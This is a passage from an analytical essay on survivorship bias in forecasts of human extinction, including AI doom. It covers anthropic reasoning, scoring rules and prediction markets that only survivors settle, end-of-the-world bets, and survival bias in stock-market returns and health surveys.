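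An SSA reasoner who learns that she lives in the first century must weight each history by the chance of being in that century, which is 1/2 if the history has two centuries and 1 if it has only one. The safe histories then count as 250. The dangerous ones count as 375, with 250 from those that last one century and 125 from those that last two. Her credence that the planet is dangerous is therefore 375/625, or 60%. If she learns instead that she lives in the second century, the one-century histories drop out. The safe histories still count as 250 and the dangerous ones count as 125, so her credence is 125/375, or 33.3%.

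An SIA reasoner gives a history with two centuries twice the weight of a history with one. This cancels the one-half chance of being in the first century of a two-century history. In the first century, she therefore weighs 500 dangerous histories against 500 safe ones and has a 50% credence that hers is dangerous. In the second century, she weighs 250 dangerous histories against 500 safe ones, so she too arrives at 33.3%.

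| Credence that the planet is dangerous | In the first century | In the second century |
|---|---|---|
| SSA | 60% | 33.3% |
| SIA | 50% | 33.3% |
| Anthropic shadow in its strongest form | 50% | 50% |

Ordinary updating, with no theory of observers, also goes from 50% to 33.3%. SSA starts higher because of the doomsday argument, according to which people who find themselves early in history should suspect that history will be short. If a third century were possible, with the same danger before it, an SSA reasoner in the second century would have a credence of 38.5%, since she could still be early. That would still be a large fall from her 68% in the first century.

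Thomas holds, without relying on either assumption, that people in normal situations should match their credences to the chances they know, and that a theory about someone who has no idea who she is should not overturn this. His argument depends heavily on this principle, which he admits is controversial. A reader who prefers SSA can reject the principle for both Jill and Jack. Both will then think short histories are more likely than their known chances, but this follows from the doomsday argument, which applies even to a Martian who was never in danger.

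### Keeping the gun

The strongest form of the anthropic shadow requires that a survivor learn nothing from having survived. One way to reach that result is to treat her own existence as certain, but the same reasoning fails for a prisoner who survives a firing squad. The forum post *Against Anthropic Shadow* argues against the strongest form in a different way, by considering what the survivor should do next.

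A player picks one of two guns at random. One fires 999 times in 1,000 and the other once in 1,000. She points it at herself, pulls the trigger and lives. Jonas Moss, a commenter on the post, at first argued that she still has no idea which gun she is holding. If he were right, she should not mind swapping guns before a second round. But players who keep the same gun survive both rounds about half the time, while players who swap face the dangerous gun once and survive about one time in 1,000.

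Moss gave up his defence and concluded that his rule was incoherent, because it treated the player's existence as given when she was learning about the guns but not when she was choosing between them. He remained uncomfortable with the idea that anyone could have observed their own non-existence.

The player can see all this before the first round, so she would write herself a note saying "if you are alive, keep the gun". Before playing, she would not choose a rule that required her to ignore the note once she had survived, and this is what critics mean when they call the shadow inconsistent on reflection. The argument does not depend on the gun being lethal. If it instead sounded a buzzer that sent her home without a prize, the best plan would be the same, and everyone would accept that players still in the game had learned something.

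### The best remaining defence

A better defence relies on the possibility of other inhabited planets. If the universe contains an enormous number of them, some will have survivors however great the danger, so the existence of survivors somewhere is no evidence that the danger is low. Many people explain the Earth's suitability for life in a similar way, by saying that with enough planets some were bound to be suitable, and that observers could only find themselves on one of those.

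If the two-century example has vast numbers of planets, either all safe or all dangerous, then a survivor's credence under SSA depends on which observers she includes in her reference class.

| Rule and reference class | Credence in danger, first century | Credence in danger, second century |
|---|---|---|
| SSA, everyone in both centuries | 57.1% | 40% |
| SSA, only people in her own century | 50% | 50% |
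| SIA | 50% | 33.3% |

If the planets are dangerous, half of them die out, so a third of all people live in the second century. If the planets are safe, half of all people do. An observer who finds herself in the second century therefore has evidence of safety if she counts everybody. If she counts only people in the second century, she was certain to find herself there under both hypotheses, so her credence stays at 50%. This is the anthropic shadow, and *Against Anthropic Shadow* finds no other version of it that works. This version requires many inhabited planets and a reference class limited to observers at the same point in their planet's history.

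"The same point" is hard to define outside a model with two centuries. The class has to include aliens, whose history could be matched with ours by the age of the planet, the age of life or the time since language began. Different choices lead to different answers. In *Anthropic Bias*, Bostrom wrote that conclusions of this kind deserve scientific respect only if they do not depend much on the choice of class, and he rejected the doomsday argument because it failed this test. The post argues that the anthropic shadow, which he later helped to name, fails it too.

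The narrow class has a further problem for a p(doom) forecaster, because it overrides the plan she could have made before the danger began. If she gives even odds to safety and danger in 2026, and dangerous planets have a 50% chance of dying out by 2036, she should plan to give danger a probability of 33.3% if she survives to 2036. Under the narrow class, she would give it 50% instead. Nobody had such a plan for the asteroids and eruptions of the distant past, so the defence is at least consistent for those dangers, although its choice of class still looks arbitrary.

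### AI doomers and quantum immortality

A related puzzle concerns people who expect AI to kill everyone but also believe that they personally cannot die. Their belief that they cannot die comes from the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, in which every possible outcome of a quantum event happens in some branch of reality. Some of its supporters infer that a person will always experience survival, because she will always be alive in some branch. *The Costs of Rejecting Quantum Immortality* counts the physicist Max Tegmark among these "immortalists" and contrasts them with "mortalists" such as Sean Carroll, David Papineau and David Wallace, who accept many worlds but reject this inference.

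Turchin and Miller (2025) ask what explanation a doomer who believes in quantum immortality should expect for her survival. AI might never have been as dangerous as she thought, or humanity might have been extremely lucky. In *Quantum Immortality*, a forum version of the article, Miller and Turchin replace AI with a guessing game. Before going to sleep, a person guesses the tenth digit of π, which she does not know. A quantum process then flips seven coins. She will be killed overnight unless her guess is right or all seven coins land heads.

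Suppose 1,280 people play. On average, 128 guess the digit correctly, and the coins save nine of the 1,152 who guess wrong. Of the 137 survivors, 128 (93.4%) guessed correctly. A player who wakes up should therefore be confident that her guess was right.

The puzzle arises if the player is certain that she will wake up. She should then apparently be 93.4% confident in her guess before she falls asleep, which would mean knowing a digit of π without having calculated it. But she could also reason that her guess has a 90% chance of being wrong, that it would then be wrong in every branch, and that the coins would still save her in at least one of them. On that reasoning, she should expect to owe her life to the coins.

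Miller and Turchin see three options. She can give up on estimating probabilities, accept that she can predict digits of π, or suppose that events that will help her survive later are already more likely to happen now. They call the last idea a "future anthropic shadow" and take it seriously, though they say they have not proved it. Their example is a war over Taiwan that would cut off the supply of computer chips and delay AI. In *Anthropic Shadow Geopolitics*, the blogger akarlin (2025) bases a forecast on such a war, but explicitly assumes that the reasoning is valid.

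All three answers assume that she is certain to survive. Without that assumption, there is no paradox. Her credence can be 10% tonight and 93.4% tomorrow if she wakes up, just as a p(doom) forecaster can hold one credence now and plan to hold a lower one in ten years if still alive. In the doomer's version, AI has a 10% chance of being safe, and there is a 1/128 chance of surviving by luck if it isn't. People who are alive afterwards should then conclude that AI was probably safe.

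### How far a survivor's estimate should fall

The two sides of the dispute imply different credences over time. The forecaster discussed earlier gave even odds in 2026 to a yearly extinction hazard of 0 or 10%, with a deadline twenty years away. After ten safe years, her p(doom) should fall from 43.9% to 32.6% even if she firmly believes in the shadow, because half of the time has passed. If Thomas is right, it should fall to 16.8%. The difference is clearer in her estimate for the coming year, which stays at 5% if she believes in the shadow but nearly halves if Thomas is right.

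Suppose there are many planets and she uses SSA with an inclusive reference class, one that counts people of all periods. The doomsday argument then multiplies the odds of danger by the same amount in 2026 as in 2036. Ten safe years therefore multiply her odds by 0.349, as in ordinary updating, so this version of SSA is not a compromise between the two views. If her 50% in 2026 already allowed for the doomsday argument, her credence in 2036 should be 25.9%, like that of everyone else who counts survival as evidence.

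The disagreement is larger for near misses. Suppose that a long record shows a crisis in one period out of eleven, and that each crisis had a 90% chance of killing everyone. Thomas would put the chance of a crisis in the next period at about 1/11 and the chance of extinction at about 8%. Someone who accepts the shadow argument would multiply the frequency of crises by 5.5 and get a 50% chance of a crisis and a 45% chance of extinction.

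## Scores, bets and track records that only survivors see

So far, every forecaster has reported her actual credence. But if she will be rewarded for accuracy only if she survives, she has a reason to report a lower credence in extinction. Selection can then distort her estimate when she makes it, before any extinction has occurred.

### A penalty that only the living pay

One common way to mark forecasts is a squared-error penalty. A forecaster reports a probability r for some event. She pays (1 − r)² if it happens and r² if it doesn't. If her true credence is p, her expected penalty is

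p(1 − r)² + (1 − p)r²

The slope of this expression is 2(r − p), so the expected penalty is lowest when r equals p. A scoring rule is proper if a forecaster expects no other report to score better than her true credence, and strictly proper if she expects every other report to score worse. The squared-error penalty is strictly proper. A forecaster whose credence is 20% expects a penalty of 0.16 if she reports 20% and 0.20 if she reports zero.

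Now let the event be human extinction before some date, and suppose that only people alive on that date pay the penalty. The first term disappears:

(1 − p)r²

The expected penalty is lowest at r = 0, whatever p is. A forecaster who believes the risk is 20% expects a penalty of 0.032 for reporting 20% and none for reporting 0%. A colleague who believes it is 95% would also minimize the expected penalty by reporting 0%.

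A rule that scores only survivors rewards forecasters for reporting their credence conditional on survival. Imagine an immortal judge who will score all forecasts of extinction by 2100, except those of anyone who dies in the first year. A forecaster who puts the probability of extinction by 2100 at 20%, including 2% for the first year, does best by reporting 18.4%. If the judge instead discards the forecasts of everyone who dies by 2100, the forecaster does best by reporting zero.

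### Pruss's rule for a believer who may die

Some scoring rules that give the dead nothing are still proper. In *Forward-looking scoring rules*, Pruss (2026) considered a believer who cares about how accurate she will be after receiving more evidence. He proved that a rule that scores her later credences is proper if her lifespan is fixed, but he suspected that it might not be if she could die at a random time. In *Epistemic utilities and death*, Pruss (2026) then showed that the rule is still proper in that case.

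Let s be a proper score for which higher is better, let L be the claim that she is alive at the next moment, and let p<sub>L</sub> be her credences p after she updates on L. Pruss gives her a score of s(p<sub>L</sub>) if she lives and 0 if she dies.

To prove that this is proper, compare p with any rival set of credences q. Someone who has learned L and holds p<sub>L</sub> expects it to score at least as well as q<sub>L</sub>, because s is proper:

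E[s(p<sub>L</sub>) | L] ≥ E[s(q<sub>L</sub>) | L]

Multiply both sides by her chance of living, P(L), which must be above zero:

P(L) × E[s(p<sub>L</sub>) | L] ≥ P(L) × E[s(q<sub>L</sub>) | L]

The left side is her expected score under Pruss's rule, since the histories in which she dies add nothing to it. The right side is her expected score if she switches to q, so she cannot expect to gain by switching. The proof requires that whenever she is alive, she can tell that she is. Pruss notes that this is not true of someone asleep.

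The penalty on survivors also gives the dead a score of zero, but it applies to the report a forecaster made when she might still have died. Pruss scores the credence she holds after learning that she is alive. When a question about extinction expires, that credence is 0% for every survivor, so they all receive the same perfect score and nobody gains by having reported a lower risk than she believed.

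However, Pruss's rule isn't strictly proper. In his first post, Pruss points out that a rule that scores later credences gives the same score to two people who agree on what to believe after each possible piece of evidence, even if they disagree about how likely the evidence is. For example, two forecasters who will both put the risk of extinction at 18.4% if they survive the year receive the same score in every history, even if one puts it at 20% today and the other puts it at 59.2% because she thinks extinction in the coming year is more likely.

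Pruss restores strict propriety by also scoring the credence the forecaster holds today. Using squared errors, the forecaster at 20% expects a penalty of 0.16 for her own credence and 0.31 for her colleague's. But today's score depends on whether extinction happens, and if it does, nobody will be left to calculate it. That is a problem for a forecasting website, which has to publish its scores, but not for Pruss, who is measuring the value of having accurate beliefs, because a belief can be accurate without anyone checking it.

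### Extinction questions on Metaculus

Metaculus bases its scores on the logarithm of the probability that a forecaster gave to the actual outcome. Its *Scores FAQ* advises users who want the highest expected score to predict exactly what they believe. This advice is right if someone awards the score whatever happens. But only Metaculus administrators can resolve questions, and none would be left to do so after human extinction.

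On the platform's Baseline scale, a forecast of 50% earns 0 points and a perfect one earns 100. Users may not go below 0.1%. A forecaster who believes that extinction has a 20% chance faces these scores:

| Report | Score if humanity survives | Score if it doesn't | Expected score over both outcomes | Expected score that someone can award |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | +68 | −132 | +28 | +54 |
| 0.1% | +99.9 | −897 | −99 | +80 |

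Under Metaculus's Baseline score, a forecaster who believes the risk of extinction is 20% expects to score 127 points more by reporting 20% than by reporting 0.1% if both outcomes count, but 26 points less if only survivors receive scores. Metaculus also ranks users by a Peer score, which compares each forecast with everyone else's and adds up to zero on every question. If the only two forecasters report 20% and 0.1%, the one who reported 0.1% gains about 22 points and the other loses the same amount whenever humanity survives to see the leaderboard.

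Metaculus corrects for a related problem. A question such as whether a new person will land on the Moon before 2030 can resolve early only if the answer is Yes. If the platform averaged scores over just the days before the question resolved, users could raise their scores by starting near 100% and lowering their forecasts later. Metaculus therefore averages over the whole scheduled period and enters a zero for each day after an early answer. Pruss's rule has the same structure, with death in place of the early answer. The correction works for the Moon question because people will be there to score the earlier forecasts, but after extinction nobody would be left to score the high forecasts that proved correct.

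In November 2017, the user jzima opened the question *Will humans go extinct before 2100?* About 1,700 people had answered it by November 2025, when the combined forecast was 1%. *Fixed typos* (Sempere, 2021), an update to a collection of forecasts, preserves the question's wording, which includes an acknowledgment that points will lose their value after extinction and a request that people predict "in good faith".

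One user joked in the comments that the best strategy was to enter the lowest possible probability, since nobody would care about the result if humanity died out. Linch quoted the joke in the forum thread *Some global catastrophic risk estimates* and warned that some forecasters seemed to take it seriously. The 1% alone doesn't show how many did.

Others in the thread doubted that points awarded in 2100 could tempt anyone. One put the chance that Metaculus will still exist at 6%, the chance that a given user will be alive at 1%, and the chance that she will still care at 15%, for a combined chance of about one in 10,000. Even a slight wish to be accurate should outweigh a reward that remote. But the person who first raised this objection admitted that it is weaker for questions that close sooner. *Five years after AGI, will humans be extinct?* (will_aldred, 2024) closes in January 2036, which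 most of the forecasters can expect to see if humanity survives.

### Markets and questions that assume survival

Prediction markets have the same difficulty. A YES ticket pays out if an event happens and a NO ticket if it doesn't. Nobody could collect on a YES ticket for extinction, so its price should sink towards zero whether traders put the risk at 20% or 90%. Traders on Manifold, a play-money site, found an exception while discussing an extinction market. Its rules count only biological humans, so if everyone had uploaded their minds to computers, YES would win and the uploaded traders could collect.

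Some questions avoid the problem by assuming survival. In Manifold's *If most of the economy becomes automated without us all dying*, traders bet on whether Yudkowsky, who expects AI to kill everyone, will admit that he was wrong. If everyone dies within two years of the automation, the market resolves as N/A and neither side wins. Like Pruss's rule, this gives traders a reason to be honest about what will happen if people survive, but no reason to reveal how likely they think extinction is.

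In another market, Manifold's *If humanity survives this century, what alpha will we retroactively assign*, a panel of experts in 2100 will estimate how good humanity's chances of survival were at the start of 2024, using a Beta distribution. Traders can therefore profit from predicting a high risk even if no catastrophe happens. But only survivors can sit on the panel, and they will know that they survived. Suppose a trader gives even odds to a yearly extinction hazard of 0 and one of 10%. Ten safe years would cut her credence in the 10% hazard from 50% to 25.9%. If she wants to match a panel that meets after those ten years, she should predict 25.9% now, although she believes 50%.

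### Paying the pessimist first

In January 2017, Caplan, an economist who finds the fear of AI fanciful, announced a bet with Yudkowsky that both men could hope to profit from (Caplan, 2017, *My End-of-the-World Bet with Eliezer Yudkowsky*). Caplan paid Yudkowsky $100 at once. Yudkowsky owes him $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI outside human control has not ended the world before 1 January 2030. Caplan wins if biological humans are still living on the Earth's surface on that date, and the debt can pass to heirs. Because Caplan paid in advance, Yudkowsky can spend the $100 even if he turns out to be right.

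Ignoring interest, Yudkowsky receives $100 for certain and repays $200 with probability 1 − p, where p is his credence in doom by 2030. He breaks even when

100 = 200 × (1 − p)

which makes p 50%. For a payment of A now against B later, the break-even credence is 1 − A/B. A forecaster at 20% should accept $100 now against any repayment below $125 and refuse anything above it. A series of such offers could therefore measure her credence, which the tickets in a Dutch book could not do for extinction.

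Interest complicates the measurement. If Yudkowsky can invest the $100 at a yearly rate i above inflation for n years, the break-even credence becomes

1 − (A / B) × (1 + i)<sup>n</sup>

If Yudkowsky earns 2% a year on Caplan's $100 over the thirteen years of the bet, the probability of extinction at which he breaks even falls from 50% to 35%. At 5.5% it falls to about zero, because the $100 doubles and he can repay Caplan from the proceeds. Caplan says he sees it mainly as a bet that real interest rates will stay below 5.5%.

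Caplan (2026), in *Another End-of-the-World Bet*, reports a second bet, with Greg Colbourn, who received $250 and owes $500 on the same date in 2030 if humanity survives. This bet runs for less than four years, so it measures beliefs more closely than the first. At a 2% return, Colbourn breaks even if the probability of extinction by that date is about 46%. Both bets cover only the years to 2030, so someone who puts extinction by 2100 at 80% but extinction by 2030 at 10% should turn down the upfront payment in both.

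A pessimist may also have a cheaper source of money. If a bank lends her $100 at 4% above inflation for thirteen years, she will owe $167 in 2030 instead of $200, and extinction would cancel that debt too. She should then prefer the bank however high her p(doom) is, so we couldn't infer her p(doom) from her refusal to bet with Caplan. Caplan also has to trust that someone who expects the world to end will set aside enough money to repay him. If she does, she can't spend that money before 2030, though being able to spend it was supposed to be her reward for betting.

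Caplan says he has never met an AI doomer who claimed to be borrowing heavily to enjoy the final years, and argues that doomers would if they took their own view seriously. This is a fair challenge to anyone nearly certain of doom by 2030. But someone who puts the probability at 20% would expect to repay $160 on average for every $100 borrowed on Caplan's terms, so she has no reason to want the loan.

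### Predicting the other forecasters

Reciprocal scoring rewards forecasters without using the outcome. In *Reciprocal Scoring* (2021), Karger, Monrad and colleagues divide forecasters with strong records into independent groups and reward each person for predicting the other group's median forecast. The organizers can pay as soon as the forecasts are in, so the rewards don't depend on whether anyone survives. Karger, Monrad and colleagues designed the method for questions that nobody can settle soon or at all, and Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock propose it for existential risk in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*.

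Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* explains that this could produce honest forecasts because, if each group expects the other to aim for accuracy, the most accurate answer is the natural one to converge on. But people can also converge on other answers. Karger and colleagues imagine Anna, Bob and Charlie, who must say how many people pandemics will kill in the next century and win a prize only if all three agree. They could all write 0 without thinking, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious work. In each case, nobody gains by changing their answer alone. The first two answers stop being stable if Bob and Charlie know that one of the three always does the serious work, and believe that everyone who does it will reach the same figure.

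The researchers tested the method in June 2021 with questions that resolved within four weeks, on topics such as the weather, oil prices and COVID-19. They offered 423 people a prize for accuracy, offered 428 others a prize for matching a panel of top forecasters, and told a control group of 433 that nobody would score their forecasts. On a scale where lower is better, the median error scores were −0.53 for the accuracy group and −0.52 for the matching group, which are statistically indistinguishable, and −0.34 for the controls. On a second measure, which accounted for each forecaster's whole range of uncertainty, the matching group did slightly worse than the accuracy group.

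For an extinction forecast, the difficulty is what to do if you expect the other group to be wrong. In the researchers' model, a forecaster cares about the truth with weight α and about the prize with weight π. Her best report is the weighted average

(α × her own estimate + π × the forecast she expects from others) / (α + π)

The model assumes that everyone receives unbiased information, so a forecaster expects the others' estimates to match her own and reports what she believes. Suppose instead that she believes the risk is 20% but expects the others to say 2%, and that she gives the prize three times as much weight as the truth. She should then report (20% + 3 × 2%)/4, or 6.5%.

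Karger and colleagues reply that forecasters gain nothing by assuming that people with strong track records are biased. They also recommend large teams, so that a fact known to one group is likely to be known to the other. If each of fifty opponents has an independent 10% chance of finding a fact, the chance that they all miss it is only 0.5%. But a forecaster may disagree with her opponents about how to interpret facts that everyone knows, and their track records come from questions that someone survived to resolve. Researchers could check forecasts from the 2021 test against events by the end of the month, but nobody can run that check for extinction. Better incentives today also won't protect the archive, because honest high estimates will still disappear with the worlds that end.

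### "Every prediction of doom has failed"

The optimist will win every end-of-the-world bet that anyone survives to settle. Caplan writes that Yudkowsky admires his perfect betting record, and the terms of their bet required Caplan to announce that Yudkowsky was trying to exploit that record to keep the world from ending. A win in 2030 would keep Caplan's record perfect, and nobody would be alive to record a loss.

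People often use a record of this kind to argue that, since the many past predictions of the end of the world were all wrong, today's are probably wrong too. We can test this argument with a hypothetical forecaster who, at the start of every decade for a century, correctly gives extinction in that decade a 10% chance.

Of 1,000 histories, 349 survive the century. Across all 1,000, the forecaster makes about 6,500 forecasts, and extinction follows about 650 of them. She is perfectly calibrated, because events she calls 10% likely happen 10% of the time. The 349 surviving histories contain about 3,500 of her forecasts, and extinction follows none of them. A historian who expected extinction to follow one forecast in ten would conclude that she had exaggerated the risk. But no one is left to read a record that includes an extinction, however good or bad the forecaster was.

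Survival is still evidence that she set the risk too high. If she had forecast floods instead, with the same 10% chance each decade, and been right, 35% of centuries would have no flood, 39% would have exactly one, and 26% would have two or more. A century without floods would be equally strong evidence against her forecast. But several floods could restore her reputation, whereas readers of an extinction record can only mark her down.

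How far they should mark her down depends on the probability she stated. Compare her with a rival who says that there is no danger. Each safe decade multiplies the odds that she is right by 1 − r, where r is her forecast, so a 10% forecast costs her a tenth of her odds and a 50% forecast costs half. If a historian begins with even odds between the two, ten safe decades have these effects:

| Forecast for each decade | Chance of ten safe decades if the forecast is right | Credence in the forecaster afterwards |
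|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90.4% | 47.5% |
| 10% | 34.9% | 25.9% |
| 50% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 100% | 0% | 0% |

A prophet who was certain that the world would end on a particular day is refuted if it survives, but someone who gave that outcome a 1% chance still gets a near-perfect score. Saying that both predictions failed hides most of this difference.

The logarithmic score measures this evidence correctly. After ten safe decades, the forecaster who put the risk at 10% per decade has a total of 10 × ln 0.9, or −1.05, and her rival has 0. Exponentiating the difference gives 0.349, the factor by which survival has multiplied the odds that she is right rather than her rival. So although a score that only survivors award is a poor incentive, it is a sound measure of evidence if the forecasters reported what they believed and the historian also considers how plausible each of them was at the start.

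Counting each person's failed prediction as separate evidence exaggerates the evidence. If a hundred people each give extinction a 10% chance in the same decade and the decade passes safely, their predictions have been tested once. If they are right, the chance of a safe decade is 90%. Treating their predictions as a hundred independent tests would put that chance at 0.9<sup>100</sup>, or less than one in 30,000.

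The failed predictions of prophets who relied on scripture are also weak evidence about researchers who rely on experiments with AI systems, unless both groups share a habit of mind that leads to false alarms. One way to look for such a habit is to ask the researchers for predictions that people would survive to check, such as what AI systems will be able to do in two years or how many people a smaller accident will kill. Those predictions stay in the record whether they turn out right or wrong.

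## Survival bias measured in stock markets and health surveys

Financial economists and health researchers also work with records that lose cases over time, because stock markets close and people in long surveys die. But in both fields, someone remains to count the lost cases, so researchers can measure how far the survivors differ from the rest.

### Why surviving markets look profitable

Over the past century, US stocks have returned about 6% a year more than short-term investments with almost no risk. Economists call this difference the equity premium. It has long puzzled them because standard models of how people weigh risk predict a much smaller premium. One possible explanation is that researchers usually measure it in the United States, where the stock market has never permanently collapsed.

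Brown, Goetzmann and a third colleague worked out how such a choice affects the record. In their model, which Goetzmann describes in NBER's *Stock Markets, Behavior, and the Limits of History*, a market's price moves at random above a floor, and the market drops out of the record if the price ever touches the floor.

Suppose the price is as likely to rise as to fall. Near the floor, a few bad years close the market and a few good years carry it out of danger. Anyone who later studies only the markets that stayed open will find too few of the bad years. The rule that gives survivors' credences a downward drift gives the logarithm of a surviving price an upward drift of

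σ² / (x − b)

per year, where x is the logarithm of the price, b is the logarithm of the floor, and σ is the price's yearly volatility. With a volatility of 20%, a price at twice its floor drifts upward at 5.8% a year among markets that never close. That is about the size of the US equity premium, although nobody could have predicted a rise. At ten times the floor, the drift is 1.7%.

A higher floor makes the bias larger. More volatile markets also show higher returns, as if investors were being rewarded for risk. A surviving market's returns are higher early in its history than later, because its price moves away from the floor. Brown and colleagues warn that statistical tests will therefore tend to reject the idea that prices move at random, even when they do.

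The drift of a survivor's p(doom), −σ²/(1 − p), has the same form as the drift of a surviving market's price, because 1 − p is the distance between the credence and 100%, where the record stops. The sign is different because 100% lies above the current credence, whereas a market's record stops at a price below the current one.

A similar bias can arise without any market closing. Economists study how share prices behave around the announcement of a stock split, in which a company divides each share into several cheaper ones. These studies in effect leave out companies whose price has dropped below its earlier average. Brown and colleagues find that this omission is enough to explain why prices seem to climb before a split.

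### How many markets would have to fail

The 5.8% drift does not last, because the surviving price soon leaves the floor behind. Over a century, the model gives much smaller figures. These are for a price with 20% volatility and no drift of its own:

| Starting price | Markets that close within a century | Survivors' average yearly growth in log price |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times the floor | 25% | 0.8% |
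| 5 times the floor | 42% | 1.2% |
| 2 times the floor | 73% | 1.9% |
| 1.25 times the floor | 91% | 2.3% |

Even if the floor is just below the starting price, so that nearly every market closes, the surviving markets grow by only about 2.5% a year.

Li and Xu (2002), in *Survival Bias and the Equity Premium Puzzle*, make this objection in general form. They derive how the average bias among surviving markets depends on a market's chance of survival, judged in advance. A large bias requires a higher chance of failure than they consider realistic given the history of the world's markets, so they conclude that survival probably explains little of the US equity premium. The same test applies to p(doom). Survival alone can lower a credence from 90% to 80% only if half of all histories have ended.

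### A century of crashes in 55 countries

A market can also suffer badly without closing, so *Is the United States a Lucky Survivor* (van Binsbergen, Hua and colleagues, 2025) studies crashes. It attributes about a third of the US equity premium to survivorship. The earlier working-paper version (van Binsbergen, Hua and Wachter, 2020) found the same share using yearly stock returns from 55 countries between 1920 and March 2020. It counted any year with a loss of more than 30% as a crash.

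Almost half of these markets had interruptions in trading. When a communist government nationalized companies, or wartime controls stopped people from using their wealth freely, the researchers recorded a loss of 100%. They returned the country to the sample once its people had regained basic rights. They had no data for Argentina before 1946 or Brazil before 1953, and they suspect crashes were more common than usual during such gaps.

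The researchers then modelled an investor who knows nothing about crash risk in 1920 and updates every year. She assumes that each country has its own yearly crash risk, and that all these risks come from a single Beta(α, β) distribution. If she knew α and β, her estimate for a country would be

(crashes so far + α) / (years of data + α + β)

Since she doesn't know them, she learns them from all the countries together. The shorter a country's record, the further her estimate moves from that country's own crash frequency toward the world average. Neither Switzerland nor Morocco had a crash, but she considers Morocco riskier because its record is shorter.

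The US stock market crashed in 5% of years. The investor estimates its crash risk at 6.43%, compared with 9.25% for an average country. The other countries' data affect her estimate about as much as another 50 years of US data with crashes at the 9.25% average rate.

Her estimate for the average country soon settles near 9.25%. The US estimate starts lower, catches up in 1931 during the Great Depression, and is briefly higher after 1937, when the United States had a crash that most other countries escaped. It then falls further below the world average over time, with small jumps in 1974, 2008 and 2020, when many markets crashed together.

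Van Binsbergen and colleagues note that such a belief should be a martingale, yet the US series has a clear downward trend. The trend appears because economists chose, with hindsight, to study a country that had avoided most of the century's disasters, not because the investor made a mistake in any year. Nobody recorded this series at the time. It shows what a rational investor would have believed under the model's assumptions, and actual investors may have believed something else.

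Her growing confidence also raises US returns. An investor who thinks a crash is less likely will pay more for the same dividends, so stock prices rise. In the researchers' simulations, actual US returns exceed expected returns by about 2 percentage points a year. About half of this comes from disasters that didn't happen, and the other half from prices rising as her estimate of the danger fell. Van Binsbergen and colleagues suggest that economists should try to explain a premium of 4% instead of 6%.

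This result is compatible with Li and Xu's, because it doesn't require most markets to close. The 2020 paper also contains some evidence that supports Li and Xu. When the researchers compared each country's average return with how strongly its market moves with the world's, the United States lay close to the general pattern, which they read as a sign that US returns have little survivorship bias. Their estimate of one-third depends on the model, including its assumption that US investors in 1920 could treat all countries' crash risks as draws from the same distribution.

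### A biased average that needs no correction

How much we can infer about a survivor from others depends on how similar they are to it. *Inference About Survivors* (Stambaugh, 2011) shows that if the others are unrelated to the survivor, its average return can be biased and still be the best estimate of its true expected return.

He simulates an asset for 120 months. Its true expected return is unknown and equally likely to lie anywhere between −20% and 20% a year, and its volatility is 15%. The asset survives if its total return over the period is above −10%. Two questions about the survivors have different answers:

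- Among survivors whose true expected return is 5%, what is the average recorded return? It is 6.3%, so the record is biased upward by 1.3 points.
- Among survivors whose recorded return is 5%, what is the average true expected return? It is 5%, so an investor should not correct the record at all.

An investor knows the recorded return and wants the true one, so she needs the second answer. Once she has seen the asset's returns, she can infer that it survived, so being told this adds no information. Thomas's argument against the anthropic shadow relies on a similar point about eruptions.

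Stambaugh then considers two assets, of which only the better performer survives. If their true expected returns are unrelated, the survivors' recorded returns are biased upward by 0.9 points, but an investor who sees a recorded return of 5% should still expect 5%. If the two assets share the same unknown expected return, the bias is 2.7 points and the investor should subtract all of it, because an equally good asset did worse and the survivor was probably lucky.

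Studies of hedge funds typically find that survivors outperform all funds as a group by 2 to 3 percentage points a year. Stambaugh argues that subtracting this difference from a surviving fund's average return makes sense only if every fund, surviving or not, has the same expected return. Van Binsbergen and colleagues cite his warning that assuming too much similarity leads to too large a correction. They defend their own assumption by arguing that the world's stock markets were more alike in the 1920s than they are now.

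Forecasters could make the same mistake with p(doom). In the earlier example of 1,000 worlds, selection lowers the average estimate in the survivors' archives by 4.8 points. But a forecaster who saw no warning and wrote 7.1% was right, so adding 4.8 points to correct for survivorship would make her estimate too high.

### Asking people whether they will live to 75

Health surveys are a closer analogy to p(doom), because people state a credence about their own survival and some of them then die. The US Health and Retirement Study interviews people born between 1931 and 1941, and their spouses, every two years. In 1992, interviewers asked them to rate from 0 to 10 their chances of living to at least 75 and to at least 85.

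*Evaluation of the Subjective Probabilities of Survival in the Health and Retirement* (1995) found that the answers generally behave like probabilities and that their averages are close to those of the population. Hurd and McGarry (2002), in *The Predictive Validity of Subjective Probabilities of Survival*, then used the second round of interviews, held in 1994, to check whether the answers predicted who would die. Of the 11,090 people aged 46 to 65 whose answers they had, 183 had died by the second round, 10,642 were alive, and the researchers could not trace the other 265.

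| | Died between interviews | Survived |
|---|---|---|
| Average stated chance of living to 75 | 45% | 65% |
| Average stated chance of living to 85 | 28% | 43% |
| Median stated chance of living to 75 | 50% | 70% |

Hurd and McGarry found that people who gave themselves a lower chance of reaching 75 were more likely to die within two years, even after controlling for income, smoking, illnesses and self-rated health. Death therefore removes pessimistic answers from the record more often than optimistic ones, just as extinction removes high p(doom) estimates more often than low ones.

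The distortion in this survey is small because few people died. The dead made up 1.7% of those whose fate was known, and their answers were 20 points lower on average, so leaving them out raises the average first answer by about 0.3 points (1.7% × 20).

More surprisingly, the survivors' average estimate of their chance of reaching 75 fell by 1.4 points over the two years. If the first answers were right on average, it should have risen by about 0.8 points. Someone who has lived another two years has less time left in which to die before 75, so her chance of getting there should normally rise. Among survivors who answered both times, 39% lowered their estimate, 34% raised it and 27% left it unchanged.

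Bad news explains some of the individual changes. A new cancer diagnosis lowered the stated chance of reaching 75 by about 11 points, and the death of a spouse lowered it by about 9. Women whose mothers had died before 75 lowered their own estimates by about 12 points. But people know they may fall ill or lose a parent and should have allowed for this in their first answer, so bad news can lower the average only if there was more of it than they expected.

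Hurd and McGarry suggest another possible cause, which is that people may have rounded their answers up in the first survey because its scale was coarser than the second survey's scale of 0 to 100. *Subjective Survival Probabilities in the Health and Retirement Study* (2007) reports that many respondents fail to allow for the rise in yearly death rates as they get older.

So survivors' estimates can move in the opposite direction from what survival alone would produce. Two years of survival should have changed these estimates by less than a point, and a change of scale or a common misunderstanding can easily have a larger effect. Recorded p(doom) estimates are open to the same errors.

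### Survivors at each date, or final survivors traced back

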